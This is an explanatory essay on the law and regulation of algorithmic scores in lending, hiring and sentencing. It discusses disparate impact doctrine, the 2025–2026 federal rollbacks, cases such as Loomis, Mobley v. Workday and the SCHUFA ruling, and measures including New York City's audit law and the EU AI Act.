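Showing a gap is only the first step in a disparate impact case. Someone suing an employer has to identify a specific practice, such as a test or a score, and show that it causes the gap. The employer can then defend the practice by proving that it is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the person suing can still win by showing that it refused to adopt an alternative that would serve its needs with less disparate impact. Credit cases have followed much the same steps.

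In 2022, Kumar and colleagues knew of no successful disparate impact challenge to a credit score. They attributed this partly to regulators' generous view of what counts as a business necessity, and partly to lenders' credible argument that they approve more minority applicants with scores than with other methods.

The third step matters more with machine learning because a developer can build many models that predict about equally well. Suppose a lender with 1,000 applicants can choose between two such models.

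| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| First group approved | 600 of 800 (75%) | 576 of 800 (72%) |
| Second group approved | 100 of 200 (50%) | 124 of 200 (62%) |
| Ratio of approval rates | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Approved borrowers who default | 35 of 700 (5.0%) | 36 of 700 (5.1%) |

Model B is a less discriminatory alternative. If each default costs the lender $5,000, switching to Model B would cost it about $5,000 in total. The lender would also make loans to 24 more people in the second group and 24 fewer in the first, so some applicants would have reason to object.

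A person who was refused a loan can't find Model B because they don't have the lender's data or software. In *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Emily Black and colleagues (2024) therefore argue that companies should have a duty to look for such models before they use any model. This duty is reasonable because developers already compare models for accuracy and can check approval rates with little extra work.

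A developer who tries 200 models on the same applicants and keeps the one with the smallest gap is partly choosing a lucky one, so that model needs another test on new applicants. A company also can't tell when it has searched enough, because there is always another model to try. And the law sets no figure for how much accuracy a company must give up. The law firm Relman Colfax spent several years monitoring the model used by the online lender Upstart, but the monitoring ended in 2024 without the two agreeing on how to judge whether a fairer model was accurate enough. A regulator could deal with the first two problems by specifying a limited search and a test on new data, but deciding how much accuracy to give up is a value judgement, like choosing a threshold.

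### The case against judging by results

Opponents of output rules worry most about quotas. An employer that selected 42 women and needs 48 to be safe can study whether its test is valid, which is slow and expensive. It can also select six more women because they are women, which is illegal but easier.

A case from New Haven, Connecticut, suggests that disparate impact law does put pressure on employers. In 2003 the city gave firefighters a promotion exam, and White candidates did much better than Black ones. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate impact lawsuit. In 2009 the Supreme Court ruled that doing so was itself racial discrimination, since the city had no strong evidence that it would have lost one.

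The search for a better model raises the same issue. Supporters point out that the lender applies its chosen model to everyone in the same way. Opponents reply that the lender chose that model because of its racial results, and that people lost loans as a consequence. The Supreme Court hasn't decided whether such a choice is legal.

Output rules also cost money. The EEOC has estimated that one set of annual workforce reports takes employers 5.2 million hours and costs them about $273 million a year, according to National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026). The estimate doesn't include the cost of studies to prove that hiring tests are valid.

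The most basic objection is that the law should punish only people who mean to discriminate. Manatt's *DOJ*, a law firm's summary of a 2026 Justice Department opinion, quotes the argument that unequal results should serve as evidence to "smoke out intentional discrimination". On this view, a company that didn't mean to discriminate has done nothing wrong, even if one group does worse on its test.

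That standard suits a manager who hides his prejudice behind a convenient test better than it suits software. Nobody at Amazon appears to have wanted its experimental tool to mark down women, so a law that covered only intentional discrimination would hardly have applied. A company could also avoid liability by never checking its results, because it's hard to prove that someone intended an effect they didn't know about.

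The quota argument is strongest against a rule that makes a low ratio illegal in itself. It has less force against the three-step test, which lets an employer keep a valid hiring test despite a large gap if there is no better alternative. But this defence is uncertain and expensive to prove, so some employers will prefer to adjust their hiring numbers. A regulator can reduce that temptation by stating clearly what evidence it will accept, which was one purpose of the 1978 guidelines.

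### The federal change of course

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate impact cases a low priority. The order, as quoted by the Justice Department, said the doctrine creates "a near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever groups have different outcomes. Lenders' success in defending credit scores shows that this overstates the doctrine's effect in practice.

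The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) proposed in November 2025 to remove disparate impact from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Most of the about 64,500 comments opposed the proposal, but Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* reports that the CFPB adopted it unchanged. The final rule, CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), took effect on 21 July 2026. Regulation B had contained an "effects test" since 1977, according to the National Consumer Law Center's critical account, *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*. The new version states that the Act doesn't recognise disparate impact. It also restricts special lending programmes for disadvantaged groups.

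The CFPB's reading has some basis, because the Act never mentions disparate impact and the Supreme Court has never ruled on the question. But Kumar and colleagues report that lower federal courts have consistently accepted disparate impact claims under the Act since the 1980s. It is unclear whether courts will agree with the CFPB, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*. Since 2024, judges have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. The Fair Housing Act also covers mortgages, and the Supreme Court has accepted disparate impact claims under that law.

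On 29 October 2026 the National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development group sued to overturn parts of the rule (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026). It was the second such lawsuit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

Employment law is harder for an agency to change, because Congress put disparate impact into Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers jobs. The EEOC has instead stopped pursuing these cases and begun removing its guidance. In September 2025 it told staff to close complaints based only on disparate impact, leaving workers to sue for themselves.

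In June 2026 the Justice Department issued its opinion that the EEOC's guidelines were unconstitutional because they pressured employers to discriminate by race. It also reinterpreted the three steps so that an employer would need to show only that a practice is "reasonable, useful, or helps serve a valid business purpose", a much easier test than business necessity. Anyone suing would always have to identify an equally effective alternative, whereas Title VII requires this only after the employer has proved its defence. The opinion guides federal agencies but doesn't bind the courts, so an employer that relied on it could still lose a private lawsuit. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) reports that some former agency leaders called the opinion a risk to employers.

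The EEOC planned to rescind its interpretation of the Uniform Guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency sent the plan to the White House for review. National Law Review points out that employers could still be sued but would lose the accepted method of defending themselves. Opponents of disparate impact complain that employers can't tell what will protect them from lawsuits, and this change would make that problem worse.

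On 28 October 2026 the commission also voted to withdraw its 2012 guidance on criminal records, with immediate effect. That guidance had warned that rejecting every applicant with a record could have a disparate impact, and recommended leaving the question about records off application forms. The EEOC said employers could keep any lawful practices they had adopted because of the guidance.

Two other proposals would make results harder to check. In July 2026 the commission voted 2–1 to end the annual reports, required since 1966, in which larger employers count their workers by sex, race and type of job. Greene reports in *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers* (2026) that the commission considers the data unnecessary for enforcing the law. The annual reports cover employees, not applicants, so nobody can calculate selection rates from them. The other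 proposal matters more for hiring scores because it would end the duty to keep records that allow employers' selection methods to be analysed by race and sex.

### What the states still enforce

States can apply their own discrimination laws, and some are making them stricter. In December 2025 New Jersey adopted a disparate impact rule that covers lenders, and in 2026 the Mortgage Bankers Association asked a federal court to strike it down. Romero's *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (2026) reports the association's argument that the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids. A national lender may therefore face an output rule in New Jersey that the CFPB has abandoned.

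Massachusetts had already applied its consumer protection law to a lender's software. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations by the state's attorney general, Andrea Joy Campbell. The company's model for refinancing student loans had used the average default rate at the college each applicant attended. According to the attorney general, this put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage, and Earnest had not tested its models for such effects. The company had also automatically refused applicants who were neither citizens nor green card holders. The settlement requires Earnest to test its models and control them more closely.

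A college's default rate measures how other people repaid their loans, so two graduates with the same income, debts and payment record could get different scores because one's classmates had defaulted more often. A ban on using race would not have prevented this, because a college's default rate does not mention race. A test of approval rates by race could have revealed a gap but not its cause.

Earnest could have found the cause by running the model with and without the college's default rate and comparing approvals and accuracy. If accuracy hardly fell without the default rate, the company could have dropped it and kept the rest of the model. Lenders need to test a model's outputs to find a problem like this and change its inputs to fix it. Now that the CFPB no longer asks for output tests, state enforcement like Massachusetts's is one of lenders' main remaining reasons to run them.

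## Who can inspect a score, contest it and answer for it?

An applicant whom Earnest turned down could not have found out that her classmates' defaults had counted against her. The Massachusetts attorney general could investigate the lender, but most people with a bad score have to start with what the organisation chooses to show them. The CCC left open who is responsible for a prediction and how someone can appeal against it. Courts and legislators in America and Europe have been working out answers, some since before the CCC's report.

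### A secret score at sentencing

Wisconsin prosecutors said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk for pretrial, general and violent reoffending. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record under supervision and the risk assessment. His two sentences totaled six years in prison and five under supervision.

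Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, partly because Northpointe would not disclose how COMPAS weighed the facts about him. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected his appeal in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Defendants have a constitutional right to a sentence based on accurate information, and courts had found violations of that right where a judge relied on a report the defendant never saw. But Loomis had the same printout as his judge. It listed 21 questions and answers about his record, including 12 earlier arrests, and he could challenge any answers that were wrong.

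That let him correct factual errors but not challenge the formula. If the form had listed 12 arrests instead of nine, he could have proved the mistake but not found out whether it changed his score. He also couldn't tell whether COMPAS gave arrests too much weight. A defendant scored with the Public Safety Assessment can check both, because its developer published the points for each factor.

The court did limit how judges may use COMPAS. A score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether he can live safely under supervision. Any report that gives a judge a COMPAS score must also carry four warnings:

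- The company has kept the weights secret.
- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet checked it on Wisconsin's population.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether it classes too many minority offenders as high risk.
- Its users must keep checking and adjusting it as populations change.

These limits are hard to enforce because a judge can nearly always name other reasons for a sentence. Loomis's judge said later that he would have imposed the same sentence without the score, and he may have been right. In Dane County, researchers could measure a score's influence only by withholding it at random from half the cases, which a single defendant can't do. The warnings are also hard to act on, because a judge who reads that COMPAS may overrate minority offenders still doesn't know by how much, or whether it has overrated the defendant.

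Loomis's presentence report had cautioned that the scores were not meant to decide who goes to prison. The tool's developer had said he didn't design it for sentencing, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016). A law-review article, *Algorithmic Injustice*, argues that the court failed to protect defendants' right to due process. The justices were reasonably worried about sentencing without scores, since judges often relied on intuition. That worry supports giving judges a tested score, but it doesn't justify a secret formula, and Wisconsin hadn't finished testing COMPAS.

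### What New York City's audits measure

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. Under the law, an employer may use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

The auditor calculates results by sex, race and combinations of the two, which would reveal the problem in the CCC's example of an employer who hired few Black women. If the tool selects people to advance, the auditor compares each group's selection rate with the highest group's, as in the four-fifths rule. If the tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median score for all applicants.

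The second method can miss a large disparity. Suppose an employer scores 1,000 people and interviews the top 50.

| | Men | Women | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 600 | 400 | |
| Above the median score | 330 (55%) | 170 (42.5%) | 0.77 |
| In the top 50 | 42 (7%) | 8 (2%) | 0.29 |

The published ratio would be 0.77, even though a man was three and a half times as likely as a woman to get an interview. The law also sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very low one and keep using the score. It doesn't require an audit by age or disability, or any evidence that the score predicts who will do the job well.

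Few employers have posted audits of their hiring algorithms or notices telling applicants about them. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audits and 13 notices.

The employers that posted no audit were not necessarily breaking the law. The city's rules cover a score only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Employers judge for themselves whether they do any of these. A company with no audit on its website may have no hiring software, may have software that it considers one factor among several, or may be ignoring the law. Neither Wright and colleagues nor an applicant could tell which from outside.

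The CCC asked whether regulation would drive firms from scores to methods that are harder to inspect. In New York a firm can avoid regulation more easily by keeping the score and saying that its recruiters give more weight to something else. It has a reason to do so, because a posted audit with a low ratio could become evidence in a discrimination lawsuit. The number of firms that have done this is unknown.

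Fines could change the calculation if the city imposed them. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) gives the maximum as $1,500 per violation per day, or more than $500,000 a year for one continuing violation. But the city's consumer protection department mostly waits for complaints, and an applicant who never learns about a tool is unlikely to complain. In December 2025 the state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit showing that the department had received two complaints in about two years. When auditors made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools, staff misdirected three-quarters of them. The department had checked 32 companies and found one violation, while the auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations.

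### Reasons for a refusal

A rejected applicant can't learn anything about her own case from a bias audit. But under Regulation B, an American lender that refuses someone must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to ask for them. Saying that the applicant fell short of the lender's minimum score isn't enough. The reasons must be ones the lender actually used, even if their connection with repayment is obscure. But the lender doesn't have to explain how a fact hurt the applicant, so "length of residence" is an acceptable reason. According to the regulation's official commentary, listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

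A lender that uses a points scorecard can find the reasons for a refusal by subtraction. One method in the commentary compares the applicant with people who barely passed. Suppose a bank with Willis's scorecard refuses the applicant who scored 194. People who barely passed averaged 40 points for having paid off a bank loan, 30 for savings and 25 for time at their address. She got 14, 22 and 23. Her largest shortfall is the 26 points for the bank loan, so the main reason is that she has never paid one off.

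A machine-learning model may not add a fixed number of points for each fact. Suppose it gives a typical applicant a 10% chance of default. A short credit history alone raises that to 14%, and high debts alone raise it to 12%, but the two together raise it to 26%. The lender refuses anyone above 20%. One common way to divide the increase between the two facts, called Shapley values, averages each fact's effect over the orders in which the facts could be added. The short history adds 4 percentage points if it comes first and 14 if it comes second, an average of 9. The debts add 2 or 12, an average of 7. The lender would therefore list the short history first and the debts second as reasons for refusal.

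Both reasons are true, but listing them together could mislead her into thinking she has to fix both problems, when paying off the debts would reduce her predicted risk to 14% and get her the loan. The explanation also depends on whom the lender treats as typical. An explanation can therefore summarize a complex model accurately and still be a poor guide to what the person who receives it should do.

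The CFPB warned lenders in 2022 that they may not use a model if it is too complex for them to work out specific reasons for its decisions. That warning was only guidance, but the duty to give reasons is in the regulation itself, and the 2026 rule that removed disparate impact from it left that duty in place. American employers generally have no such duty, so a rejected job applicant may get no explanation.

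### Two European rulings on credit scores

The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a general right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly serious effects on them. A company can still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. When the decision rests on a contract or consent, the person has the right to give their view, contest the result and have a human intervene.

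SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau, argued that these rules did not apply to its scores because lenders made the decisions. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and how it had scored her. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general description of its method, but withheld the details as a trade secret. In December 2023 the European Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

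The court wanted to close a gap that could leave a borrower without an explanation, because the bureau could say that it hadn't made the decision and the lender could say that it didn't know how the bureau had calculated the score. Whether the ruling applies depends on what happens to applicants in practice, so a lender can't avoid it simply by having an employee approve each refusal. But national courts still have to work out how heavily a lender must rely on a score for the ruling to apply, and it doesn't cover a lender that uses the score as a minor factor.

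The second case concerned what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check by the firm now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the firm had actually applied, clear enough for her to understand which of her data it had used and how. A complicated formula would not meet this requirement, but telling her how much the result would have changed with different data might. That kind of explanation would be more useful than a ranked list of reasons to the woman with high debts and a short credit history.

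The court also ruled that a company that wants to keep part of its method a trade secret must show that part to a regulator or judge, who weighs the secret against the person's right to know. This is a better solution than the one in *Loomis* because at least someone outside the company sees the formula, but it depends on the regulator or judge being able to understand it.

### Why human oversight is not enough

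Laws that protect people only from fully automated decisions assume that a person in the process will catch mistakes. Ben Green, who ran the online experiments on risk scores with Yiling Chen, reviewed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require, because they defer to an algorithm's bad advice and overrule its good advice. He also argues that having a human involved makes a flawed tool look acceptable and lets an agency or vendor blame the front-line official when the tool fails.

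Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green wants it to justify using one for that decision at all and to show by experiment that its proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the case and could reject the tool. Under this proposal, Wisconsin would have had to finish testing COMPAS on its own offenders before any judge saw a score, instead of warning judges that it hadn't.

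The evidence on bail judges' overrides mostly supports Green's first point, though a minority of judges did improve on the algorithm. His remedy is open to Grove and Meehl's complaint about double standards, because an agency that keeps relying on officials' unaided judgement doesn't have to justify anything. His remedy is also designed for governments, and most lenders and employers don't answer to voters.

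Human review can still catch factual errors, a use that these experiments don't test. An official who can't predict reoffending any better than a score can still notice that the file belongs to another man with the same name. A right to human review makes sense for such errors, provided the reviewer has the time to check the facts and the power to change the result.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

A rejected applicant may have nobody to sue if the employer and the software vendor blame each other. Derek Mobley's case against Workday is the main American test of this problem. Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and that every employer turned him down. He applied for one at 12:55 a.m. and got a rejection at 1:50 a.m.

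Mobley sued in February 2023. Workday replied that it sells software and doesn't hire anyone for its customers, so the laws on employers don't apply to it. Judge Rita Lin disagreed in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). Federal discrimination law counts "any agent" of an employer as an employer. A company becomes an agent when an employer hands it a traditional part of the employer's job, such as rejecting applicants, and Lin saw no reason to treat software differently from a person in an office reading résumés.

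Lin gave a hypothetical case in which a vendor secretly designs its tool to screen out everyone who went to a historically Black college, and the employers who buy it don't know. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination, so if the vendor couldn't be liable either, nobody would be.

Mobley's claim survived because he alleged that Workday's tools recommend some candidates and reject others. The ruling doesn't make every software company responsible for its customers' hiring. If an employer sorted applicants by date of birth in a spreadsheet and rejected everyone over 40, the maker of the spreadsheet wouldn't be the employer's agent, because the program takes no part in choosing. The company whose email system delivered the rejections wouldn't be its agent either.

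Lin dismissed three other parts of the case. Lin ruled that Workday was not an employment agency, because it doesn't find candidates for employers, and that Mobley had given no facts suggesting that it meant to discriminate. Lin also dismissed the claim that Workday had helped employers break California law, because Mobley hadn't alleged that any particular employer had discriminated, but let him rewrite that claim. The remaining federal claims were for disparate impact. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had supported Mobley at this stage, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, but the agency later deleted the guidance it had relied on.

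All of this assumed that what Mobley said was true, as judges must when deciding whether a case can go ahead. So did the next major ruling, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), which let other applicants aged 40 and over join the age claim. Workday said that it doesn't recommend anyone, but Lin pointed to the company's own description of Candidate Skills Match, a feature that compares a résumé with a job posting and tells the employer that the match is "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". When Workday objected that the group might run to hundreds of millions of people, Lin answered that widespread discrimination, if it happened, was no reason to keep people from hearing about the case. A Workday spokesperson told KEYT that the order "relies on allegations, not evidence".

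The plaintiffs have since added claims of sex discrimination, according to Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. In March 2026, HR Dive reports, Lin rejected Workday's argument that the federal age discrimination law doesn't protect job applicants. In June she allowed claims under California law because Workday has its headquarters there (Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*).

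On 14 September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify the lawsuit as a class action. They say that Workday trains its software on information about employers' existing staff, so the software learns to prefer similar people, and that rejections within hours suggest no human reviewed the applications. Workday denies this and says its tools assess only qualifications. According to the plaintiffs, who cite a Workday witness, employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers (Columbus' BIN 1230, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026).

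Those figures show why a long run of rejections is weak evidence on its own. They work out at about one offer for every 13 applications. If everyone had that chance each time, about one in 2,700 people would be rejected 100 times in a row. But if Mobley was applying for competitive jobs and had a 2% chance at each, he would have had about a 13% chance of 100 rejections even without discrimination. The plaintiffs need to compare how the software treated different groups, which requires data from Workday and its customers.

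Workday challenged the case on this point in two filings on 10 November 2026, which Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises. In the first, which opposes the class action, Workday says the plaintiffs want to combine millions of applicants to hundreds of employers over six years, and that the three features they challenge came from two different companies, which trained them on different data. It adds that each customer chooses whether to turn a feature on and how to set it up, and that the customer's recruiters decide whom to reject. On this view, a court would have to judge job by job whether Workday acted as an agent.

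The second filing asks Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Members must have been scored, sorted, ranked or screened by Workday's AI, but the company says there is no evidence of that for the overwhelming majority. They describe the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature as from the nearly 500 that had not. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data contained no ages, and gave no opinion on whether the software caused the rejections.

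The comparison between employers is Workday's best argument. If older applicants do equally badly at employers that have the software turned off, the software may not be the reason. But statements from people who joined a lawsuit because employers kept rejecting them are a poor measure of rejection rates, and they can't show whether the software made a bad rate worse. The plaintiffs lack data on age, just as lenders who can't ask about race lack data on race, but an auditor might estimate ages from graduation dates.

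The argument about missing evidence also shows how little applicants can see. They don't know which employers had turned the software on. They can find out only through the court, and that has been slow. In January 2026 the plaintiffs asked for six more months, saying that Workday's documents had arrived late or incomplete (*Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

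Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the age group, each of its members will have to sue alone, and few could afford a statistical study of Workday's software to recover the value of one lost job. No court has yet found that the software discriminated against anyone.

### The suit against Eightfold

Two job seekers, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued the hiring company Eightfold in January 2026 under a different law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970. Eightfold's software ranks applicants from 0 to 5 by how well they are likely to suit a job. The plaintiffs say that these rankings are consumer reports under the Act, and that Eightfold gathers information about people from sources well beyond their applications. The Act covers reports on someone's character and personal characteristics that employers use in hiring, as well as reports on debts.

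If a court agrees, applicants will get the rights that borrowers have had since the 1970s. An employer would need the applicant's permission to obtain the report and would have to give them a copy before rejecting them because of it. The applicant could then dispute any mistakes. The plaintiffs don't have to prove that the score treated any group worse, so they avoid the problem of missing data in Mobley's case. For wilful violations, the Act allows damages of $100 to $1,000 per person without proof of loss.

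Eightfold denies collecting data from social media and says it uses only what applicants share and employers provide. This matters because the Act covers companies that assemble or evaluate information about people to supply reports to others, and it may not cover software that only helps an employer sort its own files. Even if the plaintiffs win, applicants would find it much harder to dispute a prediction that rates them 2 out of 5 than a wrong job title.

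### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates scores in all three fields without anyone having to sue first. It bans some predictions of crime and classifies systems as high-risk if they filter or evaluate job applicants, assess people's creditworthiness or help law enforcement judge the risk that someone will reoffend.

Developers of these systems will have to manage known risks, examine their training data for bias and test for accuracy. They must also write technical documentation that regulators can demand, and build systems that keep logs and that a person can oversee. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it, and tell people when a system is helping to make decisions about them. Public bodies and lenders must also assess the effect on people's rights before they start using a system. Anyone seriously affected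 by a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role in it.

The Act closes one of the gaps in New York's law. A developer can argue that a system on the high-risk list is harmless because it performs only a minor task, but not if the system profiles people, as any score of a person's reliability or job prospects does. However, for these three uses the developer generally carries out the required assessment itself, with no outside auditor. The Act also relies heavily on human oversight, which Green thinks is unreliable, though its requirement to assess a system before using it is closer to his proposal.

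These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027. Until then, Europeans who want to challenge a credit or hiring score must rely mainly on the GDPR and discrimination law.

### State laws and the federal challenge

Colorado passed the broadest American statute in 2024. It would have required developers and users of AI in important decisions, including hiring and lending, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Users would also have had to assess each system's effects, explain refusals and offer an appeal. Legislators postponed the start from February to June 2026, then replaced the act in May 2026, before it took effect. The new version, due to take effect in January 2027, drops the general duty of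 care and relies on notices, explanations and human review.

Connecticut's SB 5 took effect on 1 October 2026. Mills reports that it bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, and calls this the strictest rule on employers' liability in any state. The law may change less than that suggests, because Judge Lin read federal law as already preventing employers from escaping liability by handing hiring to someone else. The statute removes any doubt in Connecticut, but an applicant still has to discover the discrimination and prove it.

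Since October 2025, California's employment regulations have stated that discrimination through automated systems is illegal and have required employers to keep the systems' data for four years, which would help someone in Mobley's position. Separate rules from the state's privacy agency apply from January 2027 to companies that use automated technology for significant decisions about people. These companies must explain the technology beforehand, give people access to information about how it reached a result and, with some exceptions, let them opt out.

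The privacy rules apply only where technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. This could have created the same loophole as in New York, but California counts a decision as human only if the person knows how to interpret the output, considers it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the result. A recruiter who clicks "reject" on every low score doesn't meet that test, but the regulator would still have to find out what recruiters actually do.

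The Trump administration wants fewer such laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, but that December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws the administration considered burdensome. The order criticised Colorado's act.

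An executive order can't override a state statute. That takes an act of Congress or a court ruling, and Connecticut's law came into force ten months after the order. Even if Congress passed a law aimed at state AI statutes, it might not affect the general discrimination laws that many of these cases depend on. Mobley's California claims, for example, rest on a statute that bans employment discrimination by any means and predates Workday by decades.
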